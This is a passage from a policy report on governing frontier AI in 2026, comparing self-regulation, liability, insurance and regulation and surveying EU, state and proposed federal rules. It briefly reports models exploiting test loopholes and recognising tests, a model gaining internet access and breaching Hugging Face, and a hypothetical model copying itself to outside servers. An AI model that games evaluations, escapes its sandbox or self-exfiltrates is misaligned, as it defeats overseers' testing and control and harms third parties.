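The timing of the early pledges fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to avoid binding government rules. The White House was openly planning such rules when it obtained the 2023 commitments. The EU gave its AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day 16 companies announced the Seoul commitments. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, OpenAI and then Anthropic loosened their policies.

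But the threat of law remained when the two companies did this. EU rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California passed a law on frontier AI the following month. Competition was also getting stronger, which was the reason Anthropic gave. The theory does not explain Anthropic's first policy well either, because in 2023 no law required, or was about to require, anything so detailed.

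The effect of the incidents is easier to see. OpenAI began its September pause after one of its own models gained internet access, and the changes it then made addressed that fault. The wording of the Joint Commitment also suggests that incidents influenced developers. In 2023 companies promised to test whether models could copy themselves or help hackers, but in 2026, after several models had broken into real systems, they promised to make sure that their models do not hack. Bhopal and Three Mile Island influenced the chemical and nuclear industries in a similar way.

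Even so, an incident may influence developers by making laws and lawsuits more likely. A class action followed the Hugging Face breach, and state legislators cited the summer's incidents as a reason for stronger rules. The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September may have been responding to what their models had done, to the prospect of new laws, or to both.

Conviction is the hardest motive to test, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has good reason to sound sincere. Still, more than a thousand employees signed a statement that could have slowed their own employers, and Amodei delayed a model though no incident explains the delay. Conviction probably affects which companies act first and how far they go. OpenAI and Anthropic documented more red-teaming than other companies that had made the same promises. But conviction did not prevent Anthropic from dropping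 its guarantee once it decided that its rivals would not stop.

The pledges are too few, and the groups of companies that made them overlap too much, to tell these causes apart. There is also no comparison group of similar developers that didn't face incidents, legal threats and competition. The deadlines in December and January won't settle the matter either, because they fall just as Democrats, many of whom want stricter rules for AI, take control of Congress. A company that meets the deadlines may be acting on principle or trying to head off a law.

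## When do weak incentives justify rules from outside?

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, but each decided for itself when to stop and start again. A government that doesn't want to depend on such decisions has two main tools: liability, which lets victims sue for damages after an accident, and regulation, which sets requirements for companies in advance. Both are external rules because companies cannot opt out of them, but they fail in different circumstances.

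*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. Shavell thought society had broadly chosen well between them, using liability mainly for everyday accidents and regulation to directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

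### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $20 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident from 3 percent to 2 percent. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so society comes out $30 million ahead. But if the developer can pay at most $1 billion in damages, the measure reduces its expected damages by only $10 million, so the developer doesn't adopt it.

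The developer would buy the measure if it had more than $2 billion to lose and expected victims to sue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so it could pay for an accident of this size. The developer might still decline the measure if it expected to escape a lawsuit. If victims sued successfully only three times in ten, the measure would save it $15 million.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines both weaknesses in one formula. A company's expected damages are:

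p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Society's expected loss from an accident is the chance of the accident, which depends on how much the company spends on safety, multiplied by the harm. The company's own expected loss is smaller whenever some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds its assets, so it spends too little on safety.

Like the company with $1 billion, even a frontier developer could cause a catastrophe that costs more than it can pay. A $2 billion measure that cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but it would save a company with $131 billion in cash only $1.31 billion, less than the measure costs. Such a company stands to lose more than its cash, because a catastrophe could also destroy its future profits. A specialist with $5 million reaches the limit of what it can pay much sooner, after one serious injury.

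Courts can sometimes do better than in this example, which assumes that the developer pays for any accident it causes. Suppose instead that it pays only if it was careless, and that a court would count skipping the measure as carelessness. The developer then expects to pay $30 million (3 percent of $1 billion) if it skips the measure and nothing if it takes it, so it spends the $20 million.

A duty of reasonable care can therefore protect the public even from a company that could not pay in full for the harm it caused. The duty stops working if the company is too poor. A company with $500 million, for example, would expect to pay only $15 million and would risk liability rather than take care. The duty also requires a judge to know which measures a reasonable developer would have taken, and experts in this new field disagree about that.

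### Who knows more about the risk

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company knows more than officials do. In Shavell's model, each company knows how much harm it could cause. The regulator knows how widely that harm varies across companies but not which company poses which risk, so it has to set the same standard for everyone.

Suppose accidents at three developers would cause $100 million, $400 million and $900 million of harm. A developer that spends $10 million on safety has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident, one that spends $20 million has a 1 in 20 chance, and so on. All three could pay in full, but some victims don't sue. The table gives what each developer spends, in millions of dollars:

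| | Best for society | Liability, 64% of victims sue | Liability, 36% of victims sue | Best uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that could cause $100 million of harm | 10 | 8 | 6 | 21.6 |
| Developer that could cause $400 million | 20 | 16 | 12 | 21.6 |
| Developer that could cause $900 million | 30 | 24 | 18 | 21.6 |
| Total cost of safety work and expected accidents | 120 | 123 | 136 | 129.6 |

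The uniform rule makes the least dangerous developer spend more than twice what it should, and lets the most dangerous one spend less than three quarters of what it should. Liability is still the better tool if 64 percent of victims sue, but the rule is better if only 36 percent do.

Using liability and regulation together can be better than using either alone. If 64 percent of victims sue and the regulator also sets a spending floor of $10 million, the total cost falls to $122.5 million. The floor can be less than half the $21.6 million needed when the rule is used alone, because the two more dangerous developers already spend more than $10 million to avoid damages. If only 36 percent sue, liability is too weak to help, and the regulator should return to $21.6 million. Shavell finds more generally that joint use is best unless liability gives companies either a complete incentive or a very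 weak one.

A legislature that uses both regulation and liability has to decide whether a company that obeys the rules can still be sued successfully. Full protection from lawsuits removes the reason to do more than the rules require, but without any protection, a company may have to pay damages even after doing everything the regulator asked. Protection makes most sense for products such as vaccines, whose benefits are so large that lawsuits could do more harm than good by driving them off the market.

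A uniform rule does the least damage when the companies it covers pose similar risks. This favours separate rules for each field over one rule for all specialist developers, as it does with voluntary codes. Frontier developers build similar products, and there are few enough of them for officials to study each one.

But officials may know too little to write a good rule. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that frontier models are so complex that legislators have to rely on the industry's expertise to write laws. It recommends leaving governance to private bodies, which can fit their rules to particular models and uses.

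Developers know more than officials about how they train their models, but less about the risks of those models than a chemical company knows about the risks of its tanks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could release a model with a dangerous capability without noticing. A developer that doesn't know how risky its model is won't respond to liability as Shavell's three companies do.

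Officials can also know more than developers about a danger. Shavell extends the model to this case and finds that regulation can then correct companies that underestimate the danger. Biological weapons may be an example, since government laboratories can judge better than a software company whether a set of instructions would work. Officials' knowledge gaps are therefore a better argument against detailed rules on training methods than against all rules. Officials need little prior knowledge to require developers to report accidents or share test results, and this requirement gives them some of the information they lack.

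### Harm that never reaches a court

Many courts require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose one of five chatbots wrote a fraudster's emails, and each is equally likely to have done so. Each developer has a 20 percent chance of being responsible, so none of them pays damages, and none gains by making its chatbot refuse to write such emails.

A court could instead charge each developer a fifth of the loss. In principle this restores the incentive, because every developer pays for its share of the risk. But a court would probably estimate the shares from each developer's number of users, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

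Courts can also raise damages to make up for the victims who never sue. If each victim suffers $10 million in harm but only one in four sues, awarding $40 million to each victim who sues gives the company the right incentive. The same adjustment would raise damages for a $5 billion accident to $20 billion, so it works best for smaller harms, where companies can more easily pay the increased damages.

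Google accepts part of the case for new institutions but thinks existing law can address many of the issues AI raises. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, suggests in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that existing laws be adapted to widely used AI applications. For frontier models, Walker proposes an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

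That division fits specialists well. Negligence, fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not a company uses AI, and a hospital that bought faulty X-ray software would have records to show a court, so a second statute might add little except paperwork. Existing law helps less when the victim can't identify the developer, or when the harm is one that damages can't undo, such as a mass killing.

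When the party that causes harm can't pay for it, the law sometimes makes another party liable. An employer pays for harm that its employees do at work, which gives it a reason to train and supervise them. A legislature could also make the developer of a general-purpose model liable when a small specialist firm or a criminal causes harm with it. This makes sense only to the extent that the developer has some control over the harm. It can train the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it may have no way to recognise a fraudulent email that looks like an ordinary sales letter.

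### What each system costs

Lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong, while regulation costs money every year. Suppose 2,000 specialists would each spend $100,000 a year to comply with a rule, for a total of $200 million. If one in a hundred would otherwise face a lawsuit each year, and each lawsuit cost the two sides $2 million, litigation would cost only $40 million. The rule would have to prevent a lot of harm to justify the extra $160 million. A rule for medical software may well do that, because faults can kill patients, but a rule for travel chatbots probably would not.

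The comparison comes out differently for frontier developers because there are few of them and one accident could be very large. An agency with a budget of $100 million a year would cover its own cost by lowering the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by two percentage points. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough. Developers' compliance costs and any delay to useful products would raise the reduction needed in both cases.

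### Companies that refuse to join

Suppose each of five frontier developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Four of them adopt a code that cuts their risk to 0.2 percent, and the fifth refuses. The combined risk falls from about 5 percent to about 1.8 percent, and more than half of what remains comes from the fifth developer. A law that made the fifth developer follow the code would bring the total to about 1 percent.

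An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, treats this collective-action problem as central to AI risk. It proposes supervised self-regulation, which financial regulators have used for nearly a century. It also notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation. Walker's industry body resembles the article's proposal, but its audits would be voluntary, so the fifth developer could still stay out.

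National law, like a voluntary code, doesn't bind every developer. Either might drive customers to a developer abroad, and if that developer were more careless, global risk could rise.

A government can respond by making safety a condition of selling in its own market, and a foreign company with many American customers would find that hard to ignore. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone planning an attack would look for the least protected model, so a national law does much more to prevent accidents by the companies it covers than to stop a determined attacker. This weakens the argument from hold-outs but doesn't reverse it, because a voluntary code doesn't reach the foreign developer either.

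### What buyers and officials cannot see

Trout reviews economic research on product safety and reports that companies tend to take less care when their customers are less able to observe it. Reputation can partly offset this, but its effect weakens as competition grows. The case for more liability becomes mixed when companies can credibly show how safe their products are, such as through third-party verification.

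Developers could provide that evidence voluntarily, and the auditors promised under the Joint Commitment of September 2026 may supply some of it. But a company that expects bad results has the most reason to restrict what an auditor sees. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports panellist Frazier's complaint that the unpaid outside auditors who reviewed the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face lacked access to files and left basic questions unanswered. A regulator with inspection powers can ask for such files before anyone is hurt, whereas a court can usually order a company to hand them over only after someone has sued.

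The best objection is that inspectors with full access might still not understand what they saw. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, inspectors learn very little from a legal right to see the results. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, California congressman Liccardo argues that laws requiring developers to publish safety protocols and test results should not reassure people much. He would rather have government judge which products are safest than write rules that each product must satisfy before sale.

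Officials may be able to tell that one model resists misuse better than another without knowing how much resistance is enough, and ranking models would give developers a reason to compete for first place. But ranking requires reliable tests, just as regulation does, and if every model were dangerous, the safest would still come first. A ranking also influences only people who want a safe product, so it wouldn't affect criminals' choices.

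Access is still useful because many important facts don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. An inspector can check who is able to copy the model's weights, whether employees raised concerns before an incident, and whether the company switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline.

### Who should decide

Suppose a developer believes that its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 99 percent chance of doing great good. It could pay for every safety measure worth buying and still impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. Even if the developer had better financial incentives, those people could still object that nobody gave it the authority to decide for them.

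In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, frames the issue as a choice between letting those who hold the power write the rules and leaving that to democratic institutions that answer to the public. He criticises a Trump administration framework for leaving accountability voluntary. The same concern, that developers' decisions should serve the public interest, led Wheeler (2026) to evaluate efforts to regulate frontier AI in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. After the Joint Commitment, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that developers could still define the scope of their own oversight.

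This argument applies to more than accidents. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body, an article for Brookings, a think tank, welcomed the idea of cooperation but called the proposal self-serving. It argued that government oversight is needed for much more than the single set of standards that companies want, and gave the example of data centres that communities have to live with.

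Elected governments can also choose to leave companies alone. President Trump won an election and preferred a voluntary accord, so an American who wants stricter rules cannot simply say that democracy requires them. Most of the people whom a global catastrophe would harm have no vote in the United States, so an American legislature has only a slightly better claim to decide for them than a company does.

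The argument establishes only that a public body should be able to examine and overrule a company's choice if that choice could kill people who have no dealings with the company. The body may still decide that the risk is worth taking. According to the Lawfare article, 80 percent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, so a legislature that took up this power would have public support. Polls like that are a poor guide to what the rules should require.

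### Rules that age

Supporters of regulation accept that it becomes outdated quickly. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counts more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and warns that "lawmakers tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". For example, a law that covered only chatbots might not apply to an agent that never talks to anyone.

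Waiting is also risky. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their report deliberately recommends no policy, so it doesn't say how long governments should wait.

Legislators can reduce the problem by separating duties from techniques. A statute might require a developer to prevent the theft of dangerous models and let an agency revise the security standard each year. A general duty of care goes out of date even more slowly, since courts ask what was reasonable at the time of the accident. This flexibility creates uncertainty, because a developer may not learn what the duty required until it has lost a case. It also gives an agency more discretion, so it matters more who influences the agency.

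### Capture by the regulated companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The R Street Institute uses Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain the danger. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In R Street's comparison, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists, and their sincerity makes it easier for large developers to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals.

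Large developers have reason to welcome compliance costs that take a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. A $10 million bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. R Street cites research finding that the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies that don't exist yet would also have to pay for compliance, and they have no lobbyists to represent them now.

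Exempting small companies removes most of this burden. A law can apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power, as long as it still covers a small company that builds a very dangerous model. Established developers will lobby over where the threshold is set.

Industry influence can also loosen rules. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, then removed the law's duty of care, ban on algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments. Tech Policy Press' *America's AI governance crisis is a democracy crisis* attributes the change to industry pressure and reports that more than 150 lobbyists apparently worked on it. The piece is commentary by a critic of the industry, but it describes a risk that R Street's account leaves out. If large developers can weaken a law they dislike, the remaining rules may be too lax as well as unfair to newcomers.

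R Street's alternative is to let private bodies compete to provide rules. A body whose certificates proved worthless would lose its reputation and customers, so it has a reason to be strict. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, however, those agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks that created the securities paid for the grades. Competition makes certifiers strict only if their customers want them to be. Hospitals do, because they suffer when an X-ray tool fails. A developer choosing a certifier for biological-weapons safeguards may prefer a lenient one, since the victims have no part in the choice.

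The risk that industry will capture its regulators is a reason to watch how officials write a rule, but it does not favour self-regulation in general, because under self-regulation the industry writes the rules itself.

### When strict rules cost more than they save

A rule can be harmful even if nobody has captured it. Suppose a new model would bring $3 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $50 million, so forbidding the model would cost society $2.95 billion. Requiring the $20 million safety measure from the earlier example would be worthwhile, but requiring proof that no accident could happen would amount to a ban.

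The losses from not releasing a model are hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. Woebot's users lost a carefully scripted tool when its maker gave up on meeting the FDA's requirements. In Han and colleagues' race model, forcing developers to work safely also leaves them worse off when the risk is low.

The calculation changes if the accident could be much larger. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm exceeds $3 billion once the probability is above 0.03 percent. A ban would be a mistake if the probability were 0.01 percent, which makes the expected harm $1 billion, but cheap if it were 1 percent, which makes the expected harm $100 billion. Nobody can currently measure the risk from a new frontier model accurately enough to tell those probabilities apart.

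Disagreements about over-regulation are therefore often about probabilities, even among people who share the same values. Under that much uncertainty, a rule that can be relaxed later is safer than a permanent ban, and a measure that costs $20 million needs far less evidence than one that costs $3 billion. A legislature can ask for tests, security and the power to stop a release in an emergency without deciding that frontier models are too dangerous to build.

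### Insurance as an alternative

An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent it. If the developer with $1 billion had insurance for the whole $5 billion, its yearly premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be $150 million without the safety measure and $100 million with it. The measure would then save the developer $50 million a year, exactly what it is worth to society, so the developer would buy it.

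The developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily. It has only $1 billion to lose, so a 3 percent annual chance of an accident costs it an average of $30 million a year, and it would be paying $150 million mainly to protect other people. As Trout explains, a company that could not fully pay its victims has no reason to insure the damages it would never have paid, so the law has to require the insurance. A tax equal to the expected harm would have the same effect, but officials would have to estimate the risk themselves.

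Requiring insurance can also reduce safety. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the measure, the premium is $150 million either way. The measure then saves the developer nothing, whereas without insurance it would save $10 million. Moral hazard is economists' term for the loss of caution that comes from being insured. Insurance improves safety only when the insurer's checks increase it by more than moral hazard reduces it.

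According to Trout, an insurer can do this by inspecting developers, setting a separate price for each developer, making the developer pay part of any loss, refusing to cover careless companies, or refusing claims from companies that broke the policy's terms. It can also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly support an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crashworthiness ratings.

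Trout cites strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care over environmental risks, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

Trout proposes an insurer jointly owned by the frontier developers, which would avoid some of those failures. It would be the only insurer covering their catastrophic risks, so rivals could not undercut its prices. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because that would keep the risk within the company. Trout also thinks insurance works best when a developer must pay for a catastrophe whether or not it was careless, since insurers have sometimes helped clients argue their way out of blame.

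Trout thinks insurance would add little for ordinary product faults, because customers and competition already push companies towards safer products. It would help most when a catastrophe would hurt people who are not customers. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Insurance largely can't address deliberate misuse. Nobody can insure against a crime they intend to commit, and as Trout puts it, "insurers will never replace the police". A developer could insure itself against lawsuits by the criminal's victims, but would need to only if courts or legislators made it liable.

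An insurer has limited assets too. One with $50 billion would lose no more in a $10 trillion catastrophe than in a $50 billion one, so its premiums would reflect only a small fraction of the larger harm. Insurance therefore leaves weak incentives to prevent losses beyond the insurer's means, and the remaining options are rules that prevent the accident or a government that pays for it. Compulsory insurance is also an external rule and depends on liability law, so it is better understood as a form of regulation than as a way to avoid it.

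### Product faults, misuse and catastrophes

Most of the reasons for outside rules apply only weakly to ordinary product faults. The victims are usually customers, the developer can usually pay, and a court can often trace the harm. Regulation would mostly add costs, and the objections that rules become outdated and burden small companies are strongest here. Hidden information is the main exception, because a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain can't judge the answer. Rules for particular fields are also easier to justify when a fault can kill, when a specialist developer could not pay for the harm, or when the person harmed did not choose the product, such as a defendant kept in jail because of a faulty prediction.

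Misuse is mainly a problem for developers of general-purpose models. The victims are third parties, the criminals can rarely compensate them, and courts have not settled how much the developer owes them. A single unprotected model can also undo much of the benefit of other developers' safeguards. This supports a legal duty to guard against serious misuse, especially in fields such as biological weapons, where officials may know more than the developer. The case is weaker for fraud and other everyday crimes, because a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many honest users. National rules can't reach a dangerous model that people can already download.

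A developer almost by definition cannot pay for catastrophic harm. Outsiders can't see how much care each developer takes, a single one that refuses to take precautions can account for most of the danger, and the people at risk never consented to the risk. The doubtful premises in the case for outside rules are that the risk is large and that officials know how to reduce it. Doubt about the size of the risk counts against expensive restrictions, and doubt about remedies counts against detailed technical rules. Neither doubt is a good reason to let a frontier developer keep its test results and accidents secret, or to leave the government without power to stop a dangerous release.

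## What outside rules apply or have been proposed?

European law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents and lets the European Commission make them withdraw a dangerous model. Congress has passed no such law. American rules come instead from regulators of particular fields, three states, and federal officials who have used powers that Congress created for other purposes.

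### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases the duties of general-purpose developers on what their models can do, and those of specialist developers on what people use their tools for.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The model's developer | Mainly the company that sells the tool, with lighter duties for the organisation that uses it |
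| What triggers them | A wide range of abilities. The strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ calculations in training. | Use in a listed field such as hiring, credit or policing, or in a regulated product such as a medical device |
| Main duties | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. For the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and prevent theft. | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show before sale that the tool meets the requirements |
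| Who enforces them | The European Commission's AI Office | Mainly national authorities |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, with lower limits for small companies |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025 and fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. | 2 December 2027 for listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

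If DeepHealth sells its X-ray software in the EU, the software will count as high-risk. A travel agency's chatbot will not, and the agency mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If a specialist builds a hiring tool on GPT, OpenAI must tell the specialist what the model can and cannot do, and the specialist must assess the finished tool.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, largely because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. General-purpose developers therefore face fines at least 16 months before most specialists do. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak safety floor on specialists alone can backfire, while a floor on the developer alone does not, which suggests that this order is safer. The comparison is loose because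 the Act mostly requires developers to follow procedures and sets no measured level of safety.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate" serious risks but does not explain how. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

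Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign. Those that sign can use the Code to show that they are meeting these duties, and the others must persuade the AI Office in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

This arrangement largely avoids the free-riding that weakens ordinary codes. In the earlier example of ten companies facing a possible law, a company that left the code saved $3 million. Meta saves much less by refusing to sign, because the Commission can still fine it under the Act. Meta can still argue for a reading of the Act that costs less to comply with, until the Commission or a court rejects that reading.

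Before releasing a model, signatories to the safety chapter must send the AI Office a report on its risks. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that the Code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment. Each signatory still proposes its own limits on acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024, but an official can now challenge those limits.

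### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. To get clearance for most moderate-risk devices, including much of the AI that reads medical images, a company must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

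Clearance is quicker, but a new tool may only have to match a mediocre older one. Once the tool is on the market, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the tool may have caused, usually within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall.

Medical software changes more often than devices such as artificial hips, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. A developer can then retrain its model without applying again, as long as it stays within the plan. This works for a tool that looks for lung nodules, because the company can specify the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. OpenAI could hardly write such a plan for ChatGPT, because people ask it about so many different things.

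Clearance also leaves patients free to sue, so makers of cleared devices face both regulation and liability. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that clearance generally does not block lawsuits over a device's safety, but in 2008 it decided that full approval blocks many of them.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

A frontier AI developer in California has to publish its safety rules and follow them, but unlike a medical-device company, it does not have to satisfy an official before it sells its product.

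California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. DeepHealth and most other specialists fall far below its thresholds.

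New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its guarantee in February 2026 without violating SB 53.

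The fines are also small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Bad publicity or lawsuits that use the published documents as evidence may cost it more.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Its author works for Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, but the criticism is fair for the California and New York laws. The Illinois audits partly address it, although checking whether a company followed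 its framework will not show whether the framework was good enough.

The effect of these laws depends largely on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to influence AI governance in other states and countries.

### A federal review that is voluntary in form

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show them powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

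Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict which technology may go abroad or reach foreign nationals, and Congress did not design them to judge whether a chatbot is safe. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions. Thomas calls the approach improvised and doubts that either the developers or the government think it is working.

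A developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" review now knows what may happen if it refuses. Such a threat works best when the government says in advance what it wants, as in Dawson and Segerson's example of a pollution tax. The administration consulted developers about its framework in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to give the public information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass, or whether officials treat every company alike.

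The June events also suggest that officials can stop a release without a new statute. They acted within three days, much faster than Congress could have. But they had no published test to apply, and a later administration could use the same power to punish a critic, or fail to use it against a dangerous model.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress began the year's negotiations with a proposal that would have left states with much less power. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override, and Trahan decided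 to support the bill because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. By December Congress had two more proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare with it:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
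|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What developers must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Safety standards set by the government |

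Independent verification organisations are private bodies that check developers' safety work. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official. A licensing law would at least give developers a procedure to follow, which they lacked in June.

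The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, because the developer could no longer argue that the model had acted by itself. The Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. In November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree to limit capabilities. A limit imposed by law would avoid the antitrust risk of such an agreement and would bind companies unwilling to agree.

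In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy emphasises clear rules, an outside check and room for states to add their own safeguards.

The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Starting them all sooner might leave the agency without enough trained evaluators, so it would make more sense to bring forward only the simplest duties, such as incident reporting.

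Bills like the FRONTIER Act define their subject narrowly. The act's July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put heavier duties on companies that spend more on AI, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The text of that version, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not meet that definition, and those users would still depend on lawsuits, consumer-protection law and the regulators of particular fields.

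Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

### Who writes, checks and punishes

Several proposals would leave some of the regulator's work to private bodies:

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
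|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised industry body | Yes | The industry body, with a government agency's approval | The body's own examiners | The body, with the agency and courts above it |
| Licensed private regulators | Yes, but each developer chooses its regulator | The government sets the required results, and private regulators decide how to achieve and test them | The private regulator | The private regulator withholds approval, and the government can cancel its licence |
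| Certification that reduces liability | No | A private certifier, under goals or standards that the state accepts | The certifier | The certifier withdraws the certificate, and courts award damages |

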